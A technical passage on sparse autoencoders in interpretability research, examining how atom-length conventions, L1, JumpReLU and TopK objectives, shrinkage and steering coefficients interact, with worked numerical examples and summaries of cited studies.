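For latent 1, the best scale is α = √2.5 ≈ 1.58, which makes the atom's length and the activation both about 3.16. The squared penalty is then 10 + 10 = 20. The weighted penalty is 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, and the unit-norm penalty is 2 × 10 = 20. The three objectives differ only on dead latents, which are never active. The squared penalty shrinks a dead latent's atom to zero, the weighted penalty leaves it unchanged, and the unit-norm rule keeps it at length one in an arbitrary direction.

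Dorrell takes the argument from *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008), which used it for dictionaries without an encoder. The argument also holds with a ReLU encoder, because the encoder can reproduce any such rescaling.

Bach and colleagues allow any norm as the measure of an atom's size, but the constraint and the penalty must use the same one. Suppose we set each atom's largest entry, rather than its length, to one. The contributions (6, 8) and (10, 0) both have length 10, but their activations would be 8 and 10. An L1 penalty would then favor directions that spread over several coordinates, and the optimal dictionary could change.

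Giving the activations unit variance, as Hyvärinen and Oja do for sources, would change the objective even more. For simplicity, suppose the average squared activation is one instead. A latent that is active on 4% of inputs, always at the same strength, then has an activation of 5 when it is on, since 0.04 × 25 = 1, and an average activation of 0.2. If it is active on 1% of inputs, its activation is 10 and its average is 0.1. The L1 penalty on such a latent would therefore depend on how often it is active and not on how much it contributes. Unit-variance sources and unit-length atoms are interchangeable in independent component analysis, but not in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

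### JumpReLU has thresholds to rescale

Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a positive threshold θᵢ for each latent. JumpReLU keeps the encoder value unchanged if it exceeds θᵢ and sets it to zero otherwise. Their penalty is λ times the number of active latents.

If we rescale a latent, we must rescale its threshold by the same factor. Suppose latent 1 has a threshold of 1.5 and an encoder value of 1 on the input (0, 0), so it is off. Rescaling by 5 raises the encoder value to 5, which is above the old threshold but below the rescaled one, 7.5. With rescaled thresholds, the same latents are active on every input, and neither the error nor the count changes. This objective therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the latents, so unit length is a free choice.

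Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept their atoms at unit norm anyway. They later found that dropping the constraint didn't change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but they didn't fully explore its other effects.

The method for training the thresholds does depend on scale. A small change to a threshold usually leaves every latent's activation on a given input unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would change, using only inputs whose encoder values lie in a window of width ε around the threshold. They set ε to 0.001 for all latents. At the initial threshold of 0.001, the window runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015. If we scale the latent up by 10, the threshold becomes 0.01 and the window runs from 0.0095 to 0.0105. In the old units, that is 0.00095 to 0.00105, so only about a tenth as many inputs fall inside.

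The estimates are noisy if the window width ε is too small and biased if it is too large. Because Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of each threshold, making an atom ten times shorter has exactly the same effect on the estimate as dividing ε by 10. Fixing every atom at unit length makes ε mean the same thing for every latent.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty of λ times the sum of tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖). Tanh rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1. A contribution of length 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, one of length 0.5 adds 0.96, and one of length 2 adds almost 1. For all but the smallest contributions, the sum is therefore close to a count of active latents. The penalty depends only on zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. A second, much smaller penalty keeps inactive latents from dying. It multiplies the gap between activation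 and threshold by the length of the atom, so it doesn't depend on scale either.

The gradient window again depends on scale. Anthropic sets ε to 2, which can't be compared directly with Rajamanoharan and colleagues' 0.001 because the two groups scale their data differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the input vectors a mean squared length of one, whereas Anthropic gives them an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, that average is 48, so Anthropic's window would be about 0.04 in the other group's units, roughly forty times as wide as theirs. This comparison also assumes that the atoms are equally long, which Anthropic's method doesn't require. A forum post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, recommends the method but notes that Anthropic published it without benchmarks or a theoretical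 justification.

### TopK selects latents by scale

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, train autoencoders with the TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest encoder values on each input and sets the rest to zero. TopK enforces sparsity directly, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. This loss has no sparsity penalty that rescaling could shrink, so one might expect the scale to be a free choice.

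An example with three latents shows that the unit-norm decoder is not a free choice. Let k = 2, let all biases be zero, and let the input be (5, 4, 3). In the first version, each latent reads and writes one coordinate. In the second, we double the encoder row of latent 3 and halve its atom.

| Latent | Encoder row | Atom | Encoder value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | Yes |
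| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | Yes |
| 3, original | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | No |
| 3, rescaled | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 6 | Yes, in place of latent 2 |

The original autoencoder outputs (5, 4, 0), with a squared error of 9. The rescaled one keeps latents 1 and 3 and outputs 5(1, 0, 0) + 6(0, 0, 0.5) = (5, 0, 3), with a squared error of 16. With a ReLU, both versions would reconstruct the input exactly.

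Gao and colleagues observe that a TopK autoencoder without encoder biases works like a JumpReLU autoencoder whose threshold adapts to each input so that exactly k latents are active. In the original version above, any threshold between 3 and 4 works. All latents share this threshold, so we cannot rescale it for one latent alone. Multiplying every encoder value by the same positive factor leaves the selection unchanged, so a TopK autoencoder has one free scale for the whole dictionary instead of one for each latent.

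When all atoms have length one, the encoder value of a selected latent equals the length of its contribution, so TopK selects the latents that would contribute most. When atoms differ in length, a latent with a short atom and a large encoder value can displace one that would contribute more, as latent 3 does in the example. The unit-norm rule is part of the TopK model because it affects which latents are active.

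OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, the documentation for a software library, describes an option, on by default, that removes this dependence. It multiplies the encoder values by the lengths of the atoms before the activation function and divides by them afterwards. The rescaled latent 3 then competes with the value 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the selection is the same as in the original. With this option, a TopK autoencoder again has a free scale for each latent.

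Gao and colleagues rescale their atoms to length one after every training step. They describe this as necessary for L1 autoencoders but optional for TopK, where they keep it because it slightly reduces the reconstruction error. The constraint cannot lower the minimum possible error, since unconstrained training could also find any unit-norm TopK autoencoder, so the improvement must come from how training proceeds.

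| Objective | Effect of rescaling each latent separately | Status of unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L1, atoms of any length | Penalty can approach zero | This or another restraint is necessary |
| L1, atoms of length one | Constraint forbids it | Part of the objective |
| L1 weighted by atom length | None | Free choice |
| Squared atom lengths and total activations | Penalty changes, with one best scale | Free choice once training has reached an optimum |
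| JumpReLU with a count of active latents | None if thresholds are rescaled | Free choice, but it affects threshold training |
| JumpReLU with the tanh penalty | None if thresholds are rescaled | Free choice, but it affects threshold training |
| TopK | Different latents may be active | Part of the model |
| TopK with encoder values weighted by atom length | None | Free choice |

### Converting a trained autoencoder to unit norm

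Where the scale of the atoms is a free choice, researchers can train with atoms of any length and convert them to unit norm afterwards. Anthropic does this to simplify its analysis code. For each latent, the conversion multiplies the encoder row and encoder bias by the atom's length, and divides the atom by that length. The decoder bias b stays the same.

Applied to the two latents of the earlier example, this gives:

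| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Atom | Activation on (10, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | (−1, 1) | 1 | (3, 4) | 2 |
| 1, after | (−5, 5) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |
| 2, before | (4, −3) | −4 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 2, after | (5.66, −4.24) | −5.66 | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.24 |

The conversion leaves the contributions at (6, 8) and (3, 3) and the weighted penalty at 14.24λ. However, latent 2 had the larger activation before the conversion, and latent 1 has the larger one after it. In a TopK autoencoder with k = 1, the conversion would therefore turn latent 2 off and latent 1 on. The four formulas are safe for a ReLU autoencoder, but not for a TopK autoencoder that trained with atoms of unequal length.

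A JumpReLU autoencoder needs a fifth formula, which multiplies each threshold by the length of its atom. The autoencoder in Anthropic's 2025 update stores the logarithm of each threshold, so the conversion has to add the logarithm of the length. The update repeats the four formulas from 2024 and says the converted model makes identical predictions, but it lists no change to the thresholds.

Without that change, the predictions can differ. If latent 1 has a threshold of 1.5, it is off on the input (0, 0), where its encoder value is 1. The four formulas raise that value to 5, above the threshold, so the latent switches on and adds (3, 4) to the reconstruction. A latent whose atom is shorter than one can wrongly switch off instead. With an atom of length 0.1 and an encoder value of 2, it is on before the conversion, but its converted value of 0.2 is below the old threshold. Densities measured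 after this incomplete conversion would be too high for latents with long atoms and too low for those with short ones.

### Why equal optima can give different training results

Dorrell's proof concerns the best possible dictionaries, which training may not find. In its 2024 update, Anthropic called the switch from unit-norm atoms to the weighted penalty its most important improvement to training. With large dictionaries, the old setup often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents. In the new setup, less than 1% of latents were dead. Dorrell concludes that these gains must reflect better optimization, since the optima are the same. Anthropic made other changes at the same time and didn't test each separately, so some of the gains may come from those changes instead.

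In a second comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated autoencoders, some with the plain L1 penalty on unit-norm atoms and others with the weighted penalty. In a Gated autoencoder, one set of encoder values determines whether a latent is on and another determines its activation. The two versions had a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The plain version needed periodic resets of dead latents, and about 40% were still dead at one layer, while the weighted version needed no resets. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty either, because the weighted version also let an auxiliary part of the loss train the atoms.

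Such differences arise partly because the size of an optimizer's step relative to a weight depends on the weight's scale. If latent 1 has an atom of length 5, the equivalent latent with an atom of length 1 has an activation five times as large, so the gradient for its atom is also five times as large. Since the atom is five times shorter, one step of plain gradient descent changes it 25 times as much relative to its length. The relative change in the encoder row is 25 times smaller.

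Most researchers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. The factors are then about 5 instead of 25, but shorter atoms still turn faster. In its 2024 setup, Anthropic starts all atoms at the same length, between 0.05 and 1, and suggests 0.1 as a reasonable value. At that length, a step of Adam turns an atom about ten times as far as it would at length one. The atom can then grow, which slows its turning. Under the unit-norm rule, atoms have length one from the beginning, so they never have this fast early phase. This may help explain why the weighted penalty trains better, but neither Anthropic nor Dorrell tests this explanation.

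The unit-norm rule also adds steps to training. The usual procedure removes the part of the gradient parallel to the atom, which would only change the atom's length, then takes an Adam step and rescales the atom to length one. AI Safety Foundation's software documentation, *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, explains that the rescaling is still necessary because Adam doesn't strictly follow the gradient, so its steps can change the length.

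Suppose the atom is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (1, 0). Removing the part of the gradient parallel to the atom leaves (0.64, −0.48). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, which gives (1, −1). This is no longer perpendicular to the atom, since their dot product is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Adam subtracts a small multiple of it, so the atom becomes slightly longer.

According to AI Safety Foundation, the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* found that removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector before the step gave a small but real reduction in loss, compared with only resetting the vectors to unit length afterwards. Both procedures enforce the same constraint and therefore have the same optima, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the optimization.

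Resetting an atom to unit length after a training step is not a gauge transformation, because it changes the atom's contribution to the reconstruction. If a step lengthens an atom to 1.01, the reset divides the atom by 1.01 but doesn't multiply its encoder row and bias by 1.01, so the contribution shrinks by about 1%. Converting a trained autoencoder to unit norm rescales all three and leaves the contribution unchanged.

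### Weight penalties bring scale back

Many neural networks are trained with a penalty on the squared size of their weights. Anthropic's two updates omit this penalty. If we add it to an autoencoder with the weighted L1 penalty, the scale of the atoms is no longer a free choice, and the optimum depends on whether they have unit length.

Latent 1's encoder row has a squared norm of 2 and its atom has a squared norm of 25, so the penalty, which is their sum, is 27. If atoms can have any length, the best rescaling makes the row and the atom equally long, and the penalty falls to 2‖e‖‖d‖ ≈ 14.1. If the atom must have length one, the row's squared norm becomes 50 and the penalty is 51. Doubling the latent's effect by doubling its encoder row and bias would raise the minimum penalty to 28.3 with free atom lengths and to 201 with unit-norm atoms. The unit-norm rule thus penalizes large encoder weights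 much more heavily, and the two versions can favor different dictionaries.

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds often learn different dictionaries. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether weight penalties make training more reproducible. They note that with unit-norm atoms, the sum of the squared decoder weights is constant, so a penalty on squared weights acts only on the encoder. A penalty on absolute weights still affects the atoms, because it is lower for (1, 0), whose absolute entries sum to 1, than for (0.71, 0.71), whose entries sum to 1.42.

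Their first experiment used MNIST, a set of small handwritten digit images, and autoencoders with 1,568 latents. They trained each version from three random starts and matched the latents one to one between runs. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by atoms gave the same partner, with cosine similarity above 0.7 both times. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this measure doesn't depend on scale. The table shows the share of working latents that met the criterion.

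| Setup | No weight penalty | Absolute weights | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate starting values, no unit-norm rule | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Encoder rows start equal to atoms, unit-norm rule | 1.7% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The weight penalties raised the share far more in the setup with unit-norm atoms. But that setup also initialized each encoder row to equal its atom, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the unit-norm rule.

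Jedryszek and Crook then trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, always with unit-norm atoms. A penalty on squared weights raised the fraction of working latents that were shared from under 2% to about 35%, but it also disabled most of the dictionary. With k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents still worked. This is plausibly because a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, while the penalty keeps shrinking its encoder row and making it even less likely to be selected. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they didn't train an ordinary autoencoder of the smaller size for comparison.

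They also tested steering, which means adding a multiple of an atom to the model's activations and checking whether its text changes as expected. They used a multiple of 5 throughout. Because the atoms had length one, this moved the activations by the same distance for every latent. A language model judged the results, and the success rate was 6.3% without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it.

These rates include only latents for which an automated method had produced a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If we count the 115 unexplained latents as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8.0% (72 successes in 900 attempts), and most of the improvement disappears. This assumption is pessimistic, since some of the unexplained latents might have steered the model in a recognizable way.

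### Constraining the encoder and the atom together

Brzozowski and Chung, whose alignment measure e · d is invariant under rescaling, turn it into a constraint in what they call aligned training. They require e · d = 1 for every latent. To enforce this, they train a free vector a instead of the encoder row and compute the row from it:

e = a + ((1 − a · d)/‖d‖²) d

For example, if a = (1, 1) and d = (3, 4), then a · d = 7 and the formula subtracts 0.24d from a. The resulting encoder row is (0.28, 0.04), and its inner product with d is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.

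The unit-norm rule picks one scale for each latent and, with the weighted penalty, excludes no reconstruction that the autoencoder could otherwise produce. Aligned training leaves the scale open but excludes autoencoders that cannot be rescaled to satisfy its constraint. For example, a latent with e · d = 0.5 has that value at every scale. The constraint therefore restricts the model rather than choosing a gauge, although Brzozowski and Chung describe it as removing a degeneracy.

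They compared aligned with standard training on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For ReLU autoencoders, they used the weighted L1 penalty with both methods, so the scale convention cannot explain the results. At the smallest size, about 20% of latents were dead with standard training and almost none with aligned training. Aligned training also improved reconstruction at all three sizes and all four penalty strengths, and the advantage persisted in a longer run with 500 million tokens. It also made separately trained dictionaries more similar to each other.

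The results on a practical task were more mixed. Brzozowski and Chung removed latents that carried an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, from a classifier meant to predict another, such as profession. On Pythia, aligned training did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard training did slightly better when about 110 or fewer latents were active on each input, and aligned training did better above that.

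They also tried tied weights, an older and stricter rule that makes each encoder row equal to its atom. This rule does fix the scale, because multiplying the row and dividing the atom by the same factor would make them unequal. If the atoms also have length one, then e · d = 1, so the autoencoder also satisfies the aligned constraint. Tied weights reduced the number of dead latents too, but made the reconstruction worse.

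## What does the magnitude of a feature measure?

Researchers often read a latent's activation on an input as the strength of a feature. Rescaling a latent doesn't change the ratios between its activations on different inputs. In the earlier example, latent 1 has an activation of 1 on the input (0, 0) and 2 on (10, 11). Rescaling by 5 turns these into 5 and 10, so the second is still twice the first. But we can't compare the activations of different latents until we fix a unit, because converting the atoms to unit length can reverse which of two latents has the larger activation.

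When atoms have unit length, a latent's activation zᵢ equals the length of its contribution, ‖dᵢ‖zᵢ. Anthropic treats this product as the activation even when atoms have other lengths, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) does the same. This convention makes latents comparable, but contribution length isn't the only sensible measure of size.

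### Five measures for the same two latents

Suppose latent A is active on 1% of inputs, always with a contribution of length 10, and latent B is active on 50% of inputs, always with a contribution of length 1.

| Measure | A | B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution length when active | 10 | 1 | A |
| Mean contribution length over all inputs | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Variance contributed | 0.99 | 0.25 | A |
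| Activation when active, divided by its maximum | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Effect on the output when active | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

The last row assumes that some output, such as the log-probability of a particular next word, rises by 0.01 per unit of length in the direction of A's atom and by 0.2 in the direction of B's. All five measures are invariant under rescaling, so the choice between them depends on the question being asked, not on any convention for the length of atoms.

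An L1 penalty adds λ times each latent's mean length to the training loss, so it adds five times as much for B as for A. The mean squared length, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for A and 0.5 for B, is the error that deleting the latent would add to a perfect reconstruction. Subtracting the square of the mean length gives the variance. Latents in an autoencoder are often correlated, unlike the sources in independent component analysis, so their variances need not add up to the variance of the data.

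Dividing by the maximum puts every latent on a scale from 0 to 1, which is convenient for displaying examples but removes the tenfold difference in length between A and B. The maximum is also sensitive to rare inputs. If one input in a million gave A a contribution of length 40, A's usual value would fall from 1 to 0.25.

Contribution length also has a weakness, because contributions can cancel. A latent with atom (1, 0) reconstructs the vector (6, 0) with an activation of 6. Two latents with atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also reconstruct it if each has an activation of 5, because the second coordinates of their contributions cancel. Each contribution has length 5, but its component along (6, 0) is only 3.

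*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this pattern in TopK autoencoders, where several partially aligned latents can jointly reconstruct the direction in which the data varies most. TopK training has no penalty on magnitude, so both solutions score equally well if they stay within the limit of k active latents. An L1 penalty would be 6λ for the single latent and 10λ for the pair. With such a penalty added to TopK training, dictionaries trained from different random starts became more similar. Large activations in a TopK dictionary can therefore partly reflect how the latents divide up a direction.

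### What unit does a steering coefficient have?

The simplest way to steer a network is to add α times an atom to its activations, which moves them a distance of α times the atom's length. Using the same α for two atoms, from the same dictionary or different ones, therefore moves the activations equally far only if the atoms have the same length.

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, checked the lengths of atoms from two public collections of autoencoders. All the atoms they used from Gemma Scope had length one. The 40 they examined from Llama Scope ranged from 0.87 to 2.14, so a coefficient of 10 would move the activations by 8.7 to 21.4, depending on the atom. They call the failure to report these lengths "a silent reproducibility hazard".

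Presa and de Oliveira divide each atom by its length before steering, so their coefficients are distances. The coefficients still range from 8 to 14 in Llama and from 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. Differences in atom length cannot explain this gap, although Presa and de Oliveira give them as the main cause, because their formula has already removed those lengths. The lengths also differ by a factor of only about two, which is far too small.

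A more likely explanation is that the two networks' activations differ in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the activation vectors they steered had an average length of 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore makes a change equal to 29% of the average length in Llama, 1.3% in Gemma and 0.6% in Qwen. Presa and de Oliveira used a larger Gemma model and a different layer of Llama, so these figures don't confirm the explanation, but they show that a gap of this kind can arise even if the atoms don't differ.

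Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give atoms length one and choose the range of coefficients separately for each network. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports its steering strengths both as distances, from 75 to 450, and as fractions of the average activation length at the steered layer, from 0.23 to 1.39. The fractions make it clear that the strongest setting adds a vector longer than the average activation.

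Other rules take the unit from the latent's own activations. Following an Anthropic practice, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) adds the latent's atom, scaled by α times the latent's largest observed activation. *CorrSteer* (2025) uses the latent's mean activation over samples where the model succeeded at the task. Both rules multiply an activation by an atom, so rescaling a latent doesn't change the vector they add. They can still produce very different interventions, as latents A and B illustrate.

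| Steering rule | Length added for A | Length added for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the unit-length atom | 5 | 5 |
| 2 times the largest activation times the atom | 20 | 2 |
| Mean activation on successful samples times the atom | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that A and B are active on successful samples as often as on other inputs. *CorrSteer* selects latents whose activation correlates with success, so the ones it uses would probably be active more often on successful samples.

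A fixed distance of 5 is half of A's normal contribution but five times B's, which may push B's contribution well outside its normal range. The rule based on the largest activation avoids this, but it moves the activations ten times as far for A as for B. If A then changed the text more, the larger distance might be the only reason. Neither rule is wrong, but anyone comparing two latents needs to report both the distance and its ratio to each latent's normal contribution. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend recording how a steering coefficient translates into activation space.

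When several latents are steered with a shared coefficient, the size of the combined push is the size of that coefficient times the length of the summed atoms. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three unit-length atoms in Qwen with a shared coefficient of −500. The sum of the atoms has length 1.91, so the combined push had length 955. They could therefore compare it with a single atom at −1,000, but not at −500.

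### Shrinkage is an error in the contribution

An L1 penalty makes activations too small, a bias known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with one latent, a true value of 1 and λ = 1. If the atom has length one, training minimizes (1 − z)² + z, where z is the activation, and the minimum is at z = 1/2. Perfect reconstruction, at z = 1, has a higher loss.

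For a latent that is active alone and has a true contribution of length c, the same calculation gives

z = c − λ/2

as long as c is larger than λ/2. Smaller contributions disappear. With λ = 0.5, latent A's contribution falls from 10 to 9.75, a loss of 2.5%, while B's falls from 1 to 0.75, a loss of 25%.

No convention for the length of atoms removes this error. If we halve the length of A's atom and double A's activation to 19.5, the contribution still has length 9.75 instead of 10. Penalizing each activation times the length of its atom doesn't remove the error either, because that objective has the same optima as the unit-norm one.

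Unlike rescaling, shrinkage also distorts the ratio between a single latent's contributions on different inputs. If the true contributions on two inputs have lengths 1 and 0.5, and shrinkage reduces each by 0.25, the lengths become 0.75 and 0.25. The first input then appears to contain three times as much of the feature as the second, instead of twice as much.

In this simple case, shrinkage subtracts the same length from every active latent, so it preserves their order by contribution length. It can change their order by mean length, because the mean falls more for a latent that is active more often. For example, a third latent that is active on 4% of inputs with length 12 has a mean length of 0.48, just below B's 0.5. After shrinkage, its mean is 0.47 and B's is 0.375. When atoms overlap, latents can lose different amounts, so even their order by contribution length can change.

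Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias γ. Its inverse, 1/γ, is the single factor by which one should multiply all reconstructions to minimize the squared error. This gives

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂ · x

γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the single latent with true value 1 and reconstruction 1/2. A value of 1 means no overall bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found values below 1 for standard L1 autoencoders in a one-layer language model, and the bias grew as they increased λ. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for autoencoders trained on a chess model and 0.80 for an Othello model, so the same penalty can cause a negligible error in one network and a serious one in another.

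Because γ is a single number for the whole dictionary, it can hide large errors in individual latents. Suppose a dictionary has only two latents, A and B, with perpendicular atoms and b = 0. After shrinkage with λ = 0.5, γ is 0.91. Dividing all reconstructions by γ raises A's contribution from 9.75 to 10.68, which is too long, and B's from 0.75 to 0.82, which is still too short. A separate factor for each latent would fix A and B, whose contributions are constant when active, but not the latent with true lengths 1 and 0.5, which needs 0.25 added back whenever it is active.

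Gao and colleagues measure shrinkage more directly. For each input, they keep the atoms and the set of active latents fixed and search for the nonnegative activations that give the best reconstruction. This search tended to increase the activations of ReLU autoencoders but not those of TopK autoencoders, as expected, since TopK does not penalize magnitude.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small synthetic network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. With about four active latents per input, refitting raised the L1 activations by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of the squared error. The average TopK activation changed by only 0.05%, but refitting still removed 64.8% of the error. TopK activations can be wrong on individual inputs even when they are right on average. Bal warns that shrinkage affects any analysis that ranks an L1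 dictionary's features by magnitude or compares their strength across inputs.

Refitting can also correct the bias, and so can changing the training. In Gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the penalty only to the values that determine whether a latent is on, which brought γ close to 1. In the work on board games, p-annealing gave a similar improvement by gradually changing the penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. A penalty that only counts active latents, as in JumpReLU, doesn't reward smaller activations unless they reach zero. The tanh penalty levels off for large contributions, so it should mainly shrink small ones.

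Correcting the magnitudes after L1 training only partly repairs the autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder directions and atoms of a standard autoencoder and trained a new scale and offset for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between it and a Gated autoencoder. They infer that most of the Gated autoencoder's advantage comes from better encoder directions and atoms. Two dictionaries with γ = 1 may therefore still assign different lengths to what seems to be the same feature, because their atoms differ.

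### Equal lengths can have unequal effects

Euclidean length treats all directions alike. This suits questions about reconstruction, because the training error is a squared Euclidean length, but the network may respond much more to some directions than to others. For a small change in the activations, the effect on an output is the inner product of the change with the gradient, which gives the output's rate of change along each coordinate. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.3), latent 1's contribution (6, 8) has an effect of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Latent 2's contribution (3, 3) is less than half as long but has an effect of 0.3.

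Guo and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma-2-9B with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked latents by how informative their activations were about the answer. Removing the top-ranked latent's contributions barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked latent's contributions raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as long. The researchers picked this example after the main analysis, but the broader results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of removals that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression of the output on the latent's activation.

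They also prove that activations and outputs on ordinary inputs generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary inputs only show how the output changes in directions in which the activations already vary. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on every observed input and still respond differently to a change in some other direction. So no measure based on activations alone, including the first four in the table for A and B, can replace testing an intervention on the network.

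Several groups have compared the effects of moving activations the same distance in different directions. In one of Anthropic's 2024 experiments, Jack Lindsey zeroed or doubled a latent's activation and compared how much this damaged the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of the same length. The preliminary results suggested that atoms have an unusually large influence. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that zeroing did much more damage than doubling. The two changes move the activations exactly the same distance in opposite directions, so length does not determine the effect even along a single line.

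Lee and Heimersheim pushed the activations of GPT-2 small along atoms of latents that were inactive on the text and measured how much the predicted next-word probabilities changed. At equal length, atoms from every autoencoder had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random. This is a weak baseline, because a uniformly random direction mostly points where real activations hardly vary. Compared with random directions that had the same covariance as real activations, the atoms of some autoencoders had more effect and those of others had less. Atoms from sparser dictionaries had larger effects.

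*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) tests whether latents can suppress personal information in a model's output, using other atoms as a control. For each selected latent, it picks 20 others from the same dictionary and adds their directions, scaled to the length of the selected latent's contribution. Any remaining difference in effect then comes from the choice of atom, not from how far the activations moved.

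Changes of equal length can have very different effects. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied 72 modified versions of clean prompts that a model answered incorrectly after the modification. Moving the activations halfway towards those for the clean version corrected 51.4% of the answers, compared with 2.78% for random moves of the same length. The difference was smaller in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which compared two candidate directions for the same concept. On one medical model, a direction built from atoms was about 70% more effective than the raw difference between average activations at the same strengths.

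Changes of the same size can also have different kinds of effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched their three-latent push with random pushes that changed the length and direction of Qwen's activations by the same amount. The three latents made the model fill recipes and repair instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The random pushes still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

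Atoms within one dictionary differ as well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient that raised Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate on a set of requests by 10 percentage points. Of 100 latents related to refusal, 88 reached this threshold, with coefficients between 2 and 10. The unit is unclear, because their formula multiplies the coefficient by the atom alone, but according to a later passage, the size of the layer's activations also scales the added vector. Either way, all latents at one layer of Gemma share the same unit, so the fivefold range is a real difference between atoms.

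Khan and colleagues found that steering with atoms that have many close neighbors tended to require smaller coefficients in Gemma. They suggest that pushing activations along such an atom also moves them along its neighbors, some of which promote refusal too. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of atoms that steered easily were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of other atoms. The effect of steering with one atom may therefore come partly from its neighbors.

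One response is to replace Euclidean length with a norm that gives more weight to directions the output is more sensitive to. If an output were twice as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, we could measure the size of a contribution v as √(4v₁² + v₂²). The contributions (6, 0) and (0, 8) would then have sizes 12 and 8, which reverses their Euclidean order. Changing the norm after training does not change the dictionary. Using the new norm to normalize atoms during L1 training could change which atoms are optimal, as could scaling each atom so that its largest entry is one.

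Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a ruler of this quadratic kind is enough. They turned activation vectors towards various directions without changing the vectors' length, and recorded how far they could turn before the later layers responded strongly. In one measure of the response, the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of about 70. To describe mixtures of directions, they fitted the response as a function of

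w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ

where v is the perturbation, f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit directions, and w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities. A quadratic ruler corresponds to p = 2. Random directions gave values of about 2. Directions for concepts such as gender, which they computed from pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave about 2.3. Atoms from an autoencoder gave values above 2 but smaller than that.

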